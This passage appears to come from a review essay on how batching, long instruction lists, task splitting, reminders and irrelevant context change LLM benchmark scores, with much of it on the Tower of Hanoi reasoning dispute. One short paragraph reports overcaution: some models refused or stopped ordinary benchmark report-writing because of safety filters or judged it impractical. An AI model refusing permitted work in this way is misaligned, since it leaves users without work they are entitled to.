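An evaluator who batched the questions to save money would report scores well below what most of these models can do, though the error would be small for Opus 5. The models that cut their output the most also tended to lose the most accuracy, and Li and colleagues' explanation starts from this pattern.

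### A shrinking budget for reasoning

Li and colleagues propose that a model reasons less about each task when there are more tasks in the prompt, even though nobody has told it to. To measure this, they labelled the questions Q01, Q02 and so on, and instructed the models to name the label whenever they turned to a question. They could then count how many tokens of the reasoning trace went to each one. The counts roughly followed a power law:

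reasoning per task in a group of k ≈ reasoning on the same task alone × kᵐ

The exponent m is negative, with a median of −0.54 across models and datasets. At that median, a model given ten tasks at once writes about 29% (10^−0.54) as much reasoning per task as it does for a single task. Its total reasoning is therefore only about 2.9 times as long.

Suppose a model uses 4,000 tokens on a hard physics question when it gets the question alone, and needs at least 1,500 to get the answer right. In a group of ten questions, it will use only about 1,150 and fail. An easier question in the same prompt might normally get 1,000 tokens and need only 200. The same proportional cut leaves about 290, so the model still solves it.

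The exponent varies a lot between models. Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open model in the study, had a median exponent of −0.15. In the example, it would keep about 71% of its usual reasoning, or 2,800 tokens, and still solve the physics question. It also lost the least of the open models on GPQA-Diamond in batches of six.

The data don't fit the simpler explanation that the context window filled up. With ten GPQA-Diamond questions, the average response used 8% of the available tokens, and on most datasets fewer than 1% of responses reached the limit. On AIME, about 5% of responses reached it overall, and 39% did for the worst combination of model and group size, so the AIME results are weaker evidence about reasoning budgets than the others.

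Some evidence also supports the budget explanation. Tasks with long reasoning traces usually lost the most accuracy, as the explanation predicts. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave open models one task at a time but cut off the reasoning at about the length the same task had received in a group. Accuracy again fell mostly on the tasks with long traces. Since the prompt contained no other tasks, too little reasoning must be enough to make a model fail at something it can do. The cut-off reduced accuracy more than grouping did, though, probably because a model that is going to write less can plan for it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the loss from grouping comes from shorter reasoning.

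Shorter reasoning within a group is correlated with failure, but may not cause it. Tasks that take a long time to solve may also be more vulnerable to other problems, such as the kind of interference between items that Gong found in the n-back task. Li and colleagues also tested one model, OLMo 3 7B, at three stages of its training. Its reasoning shrank by similar amounts at every stage, but it lost much less accuracy after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning. That training made the model better at coping with short reasoning without making the reasoning longer.

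Li and colleagues varied the group size, using small groups or single-task prompts for tasks that tended to fail and larger groups for the others. Averaged over the open models and every dataset except AIME, this used 43% fewer tokens than single tasks with no loss of accuracy. But smaller groups reduce interference as well as giving each task more reasoning, so the result fits either explanation. A more direct test would keep all ten tasks in the prompt but make the model reason about each one for as long as it does when it gets the task alone. If accuracy recovered, that would be strong evidence for the budget explanation.

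It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to leading commercial models. Li and colleagues could measure reasoning per task only in open models. For Opus 5 they had only the total output, which fell by 18% per question in batches of six. They also did not establish why any of the models shorten their reasoning.

Reasoning budgets matter less when each item is easy. Judging the overall mood of a set of film reviews takes very little reasoning per review, but there may be hundreds of reviews. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested models on tasks like this, which the models do well one item at a time. Performance dropped slightly at around 20 to 100 items and collapsed at larger numbers. Input length was associated with the decline, but the number of items had a stronger effect. Some of the decline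 may be accumulated error, since one misjudged review can make a total wrong. For the expense claims, this suggests that putting fewer claims in the prompt would help more than shortening each one.

### Hundreds of instructions

Companies often give a model pages of rules to follow in every conversation. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. The score is the percentage of those words that appear. When the list had 500 words, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of them.

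The models declined in three ways. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost a lot of accuracy early on. When the list was long, most of the errors were omissions, which a reminder might prevent. With 150 to 200 words, models missed words near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning.

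These numbers don't hold for newer models. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models produced similar curves, but newer ones included all 500 words. With a larger vocabulary, GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words on a 5,000-word list, despite a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750.

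A low score on these very long lists doesn't always mean that a model lost track of the words, and the percentages alone don't show the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer because some combinations of words set off a safety filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped and explained that a coherent report with 4,000 required words wasn't practical.

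GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in a report but fell below 50% with seven of Vasileva's constraints, partly because of how the tests are scored. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words is missing 50 of them, and would fail if the evaluator required every word. The instructions also differ in kind. A required word can go anywhere in the report, whereas a required number of sentences constrains the whole text. On average, Vasileva's models included required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 80% across all the tests. They wrote the exact number of sentences 100% of the time when that was the only constraint and 54% across all the tests. Because some instructions take more work than others, no single number describes how many a model can follow.

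IFScale has the same weakness as other tests in which all the instructions apply to one text, since the more words a report must include, the harder it is to keep it coherent. Kutomanov tried to avoid this by giving the model a meaningless stream of common nouns and a list of replacement rules, such as changing every "lake" to "stone". No rule affects any other, and a program can check each replacement. The experiment varied the number of rules from 1 to 256 and the length of the text from 20 to 10,240 words, and produced 642,430 replacements to score.

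From these results, Kutomanov calculated an instruction capacity of about 37 or 38 rules at a 95% success rate, with a margin of error of five or six rules. When every word in the text had to change, the capacity was only 18 or 19. Kutomanov's statistical model gives each rule a penalty that grows with its position in the list, and the capacity is the number of rules whose combined penalties would bring the success rate down to 95%. But a single replacement depends on the position of only one rule. By the same fitted curves, the model would apply the last of 37 rules correctly far more than 95% of the time if the text was short and few of its words needed replacing. The capacity is therefore better understood as an index for comparing models than as the number of rules at which a model starts to fail.

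With eight rules, the model made nearly all the replacements correctly when the text contained 64 different words, but only about half when it contained just the eight words that had to change, even though that text was shorter. The number of rules was the same, so the difference must have come from how often the model had to apply them. In a third of requests, the model also lost its place in the text and skipped lines, merged them or stopped early. This happened more often in long texts and in texts with many replacements, but the number of rules made no difference once Kutomanov had accounted for text length and the number of replacements.

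All of these measurements come from GPT-4o mini, a small model released in July 2024. Kutomanov doesn't assume that other models follow the same curves, and IFScale shows how quickly such limits can change. We can't use the capacity of 37 rules to estimate how many rules current models can follow until someone runs the replacement test on them.

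## Does breaking a long task into steps reveal ability that a single attempt hides?

An evaluator can split a list of unrelated questions into smaller batches without changing any of them. A long task is harder to split if each step starts from the result of the last, because a mistake at step 40 spoils every step after it. Researchers have tried several ways of splitting such tasks, mostly with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and they disagree about what the results mean.

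### A tedious puzzle

The puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first peg in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

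M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

You can also solve the Tower of Hanoi without any planning. On every other move, you move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. In between, you make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. You only need to see the pegs and remember whether you just moved the smallest disk. So a puzzle with twenty disks is far more tedious than one with five, but no single move is harder.

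Small error rates compound here, as they do when every claim in a batch must be correct, but over far more steps. If its errors are independent, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move solves the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). At 99%, it succeeds about once in 29,000 attempts. A model that almost always makes the right move could therefore score near zero.

### The collapse at eight disks

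In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one. A single illegal move meant failure, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

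Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with slightly more they solved none. Around the same point they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning skills that generalise to larger problems.

A constant error rate can't explain this collapse, because the models made more mistakes per move in larger puzzles, even though the moves were no harder. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that made mistakes that often would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only a little over half the time, but the models completed it almost every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

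Randomness was not the main cause either. Language models normally choose each token partly at random. When the researchers turned this off, DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% when it was on.

In the most debated result, accuracy collapsed at about the same point even when Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the prompt. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides along a row with one empty space. They had expected following a method to take much less work than finding one, so they saw the result as evidence that the models also struggle to carry out logical steps.

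The pseudocode may be less helpful than it seems. To follow the recursive method, a model has to keep track of which smaller stack it is moving, which larger stack that one belongs to, and so on, up to ten levels deep for ten disks. The tedious version of the puzzle avoids this added load. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping doesn't specify which move to make, but describes a search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends. Describing a method didn't help these models, but the experiment doesn't test whether they could follow a simple rule.

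### A reply that began as a joke

The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. It argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests, and it spread widely online. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later said that it was a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire" and saying he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that real conference submissions are often about as good. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this to dismiss the reply altogether, but at least one of Lawsen's objections was valid.

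That objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included larger groups and marked the models wrong for not solving them. They removed these cases from a revised version, but pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, a case that can be solved in only 11 moves.

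Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full list of moves for 12 or 13 disks. The first version of the reply gave a much lower maximum number of disks, because it assumed that the models repeated the whole list at every step of their reasoning. Lawsen corrected this in the revised version and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the maximum. With eight disks, the list takes only about 2,550 tokens.

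The revised version suggests instead that the models stopped because they expected the answer to be too long. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". This might explain why some answers break off early, but not why a model gets move 40 wrong.

As further evidence, Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

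This shows that the models could state a correct method, which a failed list of moves might lead you to doubt. It gives little evidence that they worked the method out, since Shojaee and colleagues note that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. It also doesn't show that the models could follow the method themselves, because a computer would make all the moves. Whether they could follow it matters to someone studying how models reason over many steps, though not to a company that wants a working program.

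### A few moves at a time

To test whether shorter answers would help, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position that the previous moves had produced. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up.

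They also had two copies of the model take turns, each proposing the next few moves. This went worse, and problems appeared with as few as four disks. The two copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

The River Crossing puzzle gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So a puzzle with a longer solution isn't necessarily harder for a model.

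Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed a different part of the load, the need to track the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time by calling a tool, and the software blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. Performance collapsed with even fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models often got stuck in loops, returning to an earlier position and repeating the same moves. The researchers ran each test only once and stopped at eight disks, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

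These experiments count against the idea that answer length or tracking the disks explains the whole failure. They don't rule out load as a cause, because both changes made something else harder. As Su and colleagues point out, a model writing the full solution can start from a familiar position and may partly remember the standard sequence of moves. A model starting in the middle of the puzzle has to work out which smaller stack to move. The researchers didn't give the model a rule for choosing the next move in either experiment. Su and colleagues also left every earlier move in the context, including the bad ones, and other experiments show that this can hurt performance.

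### Following a plan for a long time

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). To test execution alone, they gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed.

Their task works like this:

1. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99.
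2. On each turn, the model receives one of the words.
3. It looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct answers to "apple" and then "chair" are the running totals, 12 and 7. The hundredth turn seems no harder than the first.

The researchers started with models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If p is the accuracy on each step and never changes, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s is

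H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. Qwen3-32B did much worse because its accuracy declined as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied the share that were wrong. Three very large models were almost perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, so the length of the conversation wasn't the problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Hu and Lewis had seen something similar on the n-back task, where a model's own mistakes seemed to serve as examples of how to answer. Removing the history reduced the effect, and so did reasoning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did just as well on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong.

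Reasoning also let models do far more in a single response. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models couldn't manage more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, these lengths correspond to accuracies of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99% per word. A test with only a few steps would hardly distinguish these models, although GPT-5 can handle a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro can.

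Adding up numbers is much simpler than most long tasks, and the researchers don't claim that success at it is enough for real work. But the experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when it has the plan, the knowledge and the ability to do each step.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write a separate reasoning trace. For every one of the 1,048,575 moves, the system did the following:

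1. It started a fresh call to the model. The prompt contained the rules of the puzzle, the simple rule for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position, but no other history.
2. The model wrote down one move and the position that would result.
3. The software discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It collected more responses until one answer was three votes ahead of every other answer.
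5. It put the winning move and position into the prompt for the next call.

The software discarded long and badly formatted responses because they were often signs of confused reasoning. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short responses but about 1 in 10 for responses over roughly 700 tokens. In one long response, the model misread which disks were on top, could not reconcile the rule with that misreading, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

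The voting then turned a small error rate into a tiny one. Suppose each response is right with probability p, all the wrong responses agree with one another, and the vote continues until one answer is k votes ahead. The chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, so the system has a 99.9% chance of completing all million moves. If p is 0.99, that chance falls to about 34%. Without voting, even the model with 99.9% accuracy would have almost no chance of finishing.

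Voting explains only part of the system's success. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, one call per move without voting would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, whereas models in the experiment by Shojaee and colleagues made mistakes more often in larger puzzles. The groups used different models, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the extra difficulty of larger puzzles came from having to do the whole puzzle at once.

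The voting formula assumes that the model's errors on a given move are independent, which was almost true here. One move needed 18 votes because the model kept mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If that mistake had been more common than the right answer, further votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

### When the steps are too small

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this happens. They gave models a strategy for choosing each move and compared three ways of using it. The model either wrote the whole solution in a single response, did as many moves as it could and then started again from the position it had reached, or got a fresh call for each move. This comparison is cleaner than the earlier ones because the models and the strategy stayed the same.

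Making a separate model call for each move generally worked best on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. It even beat restarting, which also keeps the context short, so isolating each move seems to help beyond shortening the context. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better with restarts on large Checker Jumping puzzles.

Voting worked well for the Tower of Hanoi because every move had a low error rate. In Checker Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. These results are for GPT-5.2, which Pushkin and Abbé ran at a low reasoning setting:

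| Checkers of each colour | One response per move | Voting on each move | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, the model always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour and never with 15, although the larger puzzle takes only 31 more moves. A model that simply got worse as puzzles got longer wouldn't show this pattern. Consistently getting one move wrong is enough to make the model fail every time.

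The difficult moves differed from model to model, so they probably aren't difficult in themselves. Pushkin and Abbé found that when the model made a mistake, it had usually picked a good move but then copied the board incorrectly, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of the same colour. Dai and Fan's counting experiments showed the same weakness with identical items. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi all have different numbers, which may be why the models had less trouble with them. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but didn't test this.

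They instead gave the model some context back. If the votes on a move disagreed, they asked the model for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. They then counted votes for the disputed move across these longer answers. This raised the success rates to those in the last column, because a model that gets a move wrong in isolation often gets it right as part of a sequence. For 17 checkers, they also had to increase the number of initial votes, because the votes too often agreed on a wrong move.

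With 13 checkers of each colour, the method used about 7 million tokens per solution for o4-mini, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone and 460,000 for one response per move. Evaluators can also divide a task too finely. An evaluator who gave GPT-5.2 one move at a time would conclude that it couldn't solve the puzzle with 15 checkers, but the model solves it every time with a little more context.

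GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these experiments, and the models that collapsed at eight disks came out in early 2025 or earlier. Those models also failed at Checker Jumping with only four checkers of each colour. We shouldn't treat either figure as a limit on what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

### Knowing, doing and dividing the work

The two sides of the dispute were partly talking about different abilities. One is knowing a procedure well enough to state it or write it as a program. Another is executing it reliably over many steps. A third is deciding how to divide the work, such as how many moves to attempt at once, what to write down and when to check the result. The Tower of Hanoi experiments differed in which of these they left to the model.

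| Experiment | Who supplied the procedure | Who kept track of the disks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, rules only | Model | Model | Collapse from 7 or 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues, with pseudocode | Researchers | Model | Collapse at about the same point |
| Lawsen | Model | Computer program | 15 disks, in a few trials |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Model | Model, with a fresh start every few moves | Failure from about 8 disks |
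| Su and colleagues | Model | Software | Collapse earlier than in a single attempt |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Researchers | Model for one move, then software | 20 disks without a mistake |

Only Meyerson and colleagues both gave the model a simple rule and kept track of the puzzle for it, using software that carried the position from one call to the next. Their result shows that a small model can apply that rule correctly to almost any position. It doesn't show that the model could have found the rule, or thought of splitting the puzzle into single moves and voting on each, because the researchers did that for it. They acknowledge this and describe their experiment as a test of execution, not insight.

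Whether a single attempt hides a model's ability depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A low score on a long unaided attempt can badly understate how well a model applies a known rule, but it is accurate as a measure of whether the model can finish a long job without help.

A model can also do some of the work of dividing a task into steps. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini multiply pairs of five-digit and six-digit numbers. In some calls the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, in others it voted on the proposals, and in others it solved the pieces and combined the answers. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit problem right and about 95% of the six-digit ones, well above what the same model achieved in one attempt. The researchers still decided that each split would have two parts, how many times the system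 could split a problem, and when to hold a vote, but the model chose the split itself, which it never had to do in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. Many scaffolds for AI agents now leave much more of the planning to the model, so a test that uses one measures planning as well as execution.

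## Does it help to put the needed information next to the question and remove the rest?

An evaluator can break a task into steps so that the model has less to do at once, or keep the task the same and change the text around it. Suppose the receipt rule for the expense claims is on page 3 of a forty-page staff handbook. If the prompt doesn't include the rule, the evaluator could copy it in as a reference. If the prompt begins with the rule, the evaluator could repeat it after the last claim as a reminder. If the prompt contains the whole handbook, the evaluator could delete the pages about parking and holidays.

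With a reference, the model doesn't need to know the rule already. A reminder makes an instruction harder to overlook, and deleting unneeded text leaves less to search. All three changes can raise scores, but many of the experiments on them also changed something else.

### A reference that models could barely use

The dispute about letter puzzles that Millière and Rathkopf discuss shows that putting the needed information in the prompt is not always enough. In a typical puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) used a shuffled alphabet that began x y l k w b, so the letter after k was w. GPT-3 did badly even though the prompt listed the whole shuffled alphabet, while people still did well.

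Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) proposed that the obstacle was counting positions. To test this, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, they gave shuffled puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually wrote a short program to convert each letter to its position number. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as people did.

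In the 2025 journal version, Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 without code solved only 21.7% of the problems. When they told the version with code not to use it, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the versions. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped less. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 gave the correct answer only 10.8% of the time.

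Lewis and Mitchell objected in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the puzzles don't require counting. You can see that w comes after k in an altered alphabet without knowing that k is the fourth letter. When they asked GPT-4 for the letter before or after a given one in an altered alphabet, it was right at least 97% of the time. But on the simplest puzzles, averaged over normal and altered alphabets, it scored 45% and people scored 75%.

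Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness on puzzles without alphabets, in which the solver fills in the missing number in a grid. When they moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people did slightly better. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, so it had not simply misread the grid.

These results weaken the counting explanation but don't refute it. Naming the next letter on request is easier than inferring that the rule is "next letter", finding the right place in the list and applying the rule there. Lewis and Mitchell also had the models do all of this without writing anything down.

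They also objected that turning letters into numbers defeats the purpose of the puzzles, whose inventors wanted to keep arithmetic out of them. Millière and Rathkopf would call this mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks a general ability if its method differs from a person's. Their own test is whether the method works across a wide range of cases. By that standard, the results with code are mixed. Going by the error counts in Webb and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4 solved 64 of 80 puzzles of four types, but only 6 of 40 that involved repairing or sorting a sequence. In 22 of those 34 failures, though, its answer followed another rule that also fitted the example.

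In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults and with children aged seven to nine. All three groups solved the same five puzzles, or close variants of them, in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
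| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |

Every prompt listed the letters or symbols in order, so the models didn't have to remember them. Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring items about equally well in all three lists, so it could read them. But Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, which left the models no room to write out their working. They had to look up several items in the list, infer a rule and apply it before writing anything.

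These experiments show that giving a model a reference can replace one demand with another, because the model then has to use the reference. This may also be why the recursive pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The experiments don't settle whether the models of 2024 could reason by analogy.

### Reminders

In psychology, prospective memory means remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People are more likely to forget if they are doing something demanding in the meantime. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) looked for the same pattern in three language models. Each of 90 prompts combined a writing task with a format requirement that a program could check, such as using only capital letters or ending with a particular phrase. Mittal then added other work to the end of the prompt, such as trivia questions, arithmetic problems or an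 article to summarise.

Mittal reports a resulting loss in compliance of 2% to 21%, although the detailed results range from about 1 to 20 percentage points. Five arithmetic problems had the largest effect. In another set of prompts, Mittal put the requirement under a heading that called it important and ended with a sentence telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions.

| Model | Writing task only | Writing task and five arithmetic problems | Five arithmetic problems with heading and reminder |
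|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 66.7% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.3% | 72.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.9% | 70.4% | 98.1% |

The reminder seems to do more than restore the lost compliance, but the prompts in the last column also left out the original writing task. The model had less to do and only one place to apply the requirement, which may be why compliance was higher than when the model had only the writing task. To isolate the reminder's effect, Mittal would have had to add the final sentence to the prompts in the middle column and change nothing else.

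It is also unclear how much of the loss was forgetting. Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of a response. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's compliance with the required closing phrase fell by 50 points, whereas compliance with bans on particular words hardly changed. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply a ban to every token it writes but has to wait until the end to add a closing phrase. However, the prompt asked for an essay with a certain ending and then "additionally" for the answer to a problem, so a model that ended the essay with the phrase and then solved the problem would fail the check without having forgotten anything. Mittal also used only six prompts for each type of requirement.

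Reminders also helped in MMMT-IF, a 2024 test of instruction-following over many turns of conversation, where repeating all the requirements raised compliance by 22.3 points.

A reminder may also draw effort away from the main task. With no format requirement, o4-mini solved 93.3% of single arithmetic problems. With three problems, a format requirement and a reminder, its accuracy was 26.7%. These conditions differ in the number of problems as well as the format, and accuracy with five problems was higher, at 53.7%, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the reminder. But an evaluator who adds a reminder should score the task as well as the format, in case improving one worsens the other.

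### Separating difficulty from distraction

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, distinguishes two kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and depends on how many parts of it a person has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from things in the presentation that the task doesn't need, such as irrelevant text or a confusing layout. Extraneous load is a task demand unless the test is meant to measure how well someone copes with it. Handling intrinsic load is often part of the ability being tested, so removing that load would make the test easier without making it a more accurate measure of the ability.

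*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 reasoning models on logic puzzles that vary these loads separately. A puzzle describes several people, including what they are wearing and what music they last heard. It then gives a series of updates, such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." The model has to apply the updates in order and answer a question about one person, such as what colour Brent's socks are.

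The researchers varied the intrinsic difficulty (the number of people, attributes and conditions), the number of updates, and the share of updates that affect the person in the question. They then fitted a formula to each model's results:

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁d + b₂ log₁₀N + b₃ρ + b₄ρ²

Here d is the difficulty, N is the number of updates and ρ is the share that are relevant. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For GPT-5, b₁ is −0.39 and b₂ is −5.11. Raising the difficulty from 1 to 10, the full range in the study, therefore divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 33. Raising the number of updates from 20 to 250 divides them by about 270. Changing the share of relevant updates alters them by at most a factor of six or seven. GPT-5's measured accuracy fell from 100% with 20 updates to 76% with 250. The only other model above 50% with 250 updates was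 o3.

A puzzle with 250 updates gives the model more to do as well as more to read, so we can't conclude that long text was the main problem. The share of relevant updates doesn't measure distraction alone, because at a given length, puzzles with fewer distractions involve more tracking. In a puzzle with 100 updates, a share of 5% means 5 changes to track and 95 to ignore, while a share of 95% means the opposite. This tradeoff may be why most models did worst somewhere in the middle, typically when 25% to 50% of the updates were relevant. Deleting the irrelevant updates would remove the distractions without changing the amount of tracking.

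Some of the scores also reflect a limit on output. Kaiser and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and the response together. Of 350 puzzles with 250 updates each, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of tokens on 280 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 268, compared with 32 for GPT-5. The Gemini results for these puzzles mostly reflect how much the models wrote, and we can't tell whether they would have found the answer with a higher limit.

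*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) tests more directly how much removing irrelevant text might help, because it adds such text while keeping the questions the same. Its benchmark, Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation, has 200 questions that require the model to combine facts from several passages. Adapala mixed these passages with others from unrelated documents. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of the questions correctly with no irrelevant text, 82% when irrelevant text made up 20% of the prompt, 78% at 50% and 72% at 80%.

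To check whether length was the cause, Adapala also tried neutral filler of the same length. Gemini then scored 82%, which isn't reliably different from 85%. Unrelated documents therefore seem to do more harm than neutral text, presumably because they contain facts that could be mistaken for relevant ones. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the margins of error around 72% and 82% overlap.

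The other four models provide very little evidence about load. GPT-4o's score fell from 65% to 55%, but about a third of its responses initially had no final answer, often because they were cut off. Adapala reduced this to 12% with a stricter answer format and some repairs, but the missing answers could still account for the 10-point drop. The remaining three models scored 0% even without irrelevant text, and a model that cannot do the task will score zero however light the other demands are. It is surprising that a model as large as Llama 3 70B, one of the three, got none of the 200 questions right. Scoring required an exact match, so some correct answers in the wrong form may have counted as failures.

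### When the model finds the passage and still fails

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that long prompts cause errors because models can't find the relevant part. They made that part very easy to find by putting it at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with essays as filler in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the relevant text and the question word for word.

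Du and colleagues padded multiple-choice problems with essays to make prompts of 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them dropped by 24.2% compared with the short versions. When the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, accuracy fell less, but two small open models still did worse on every task.

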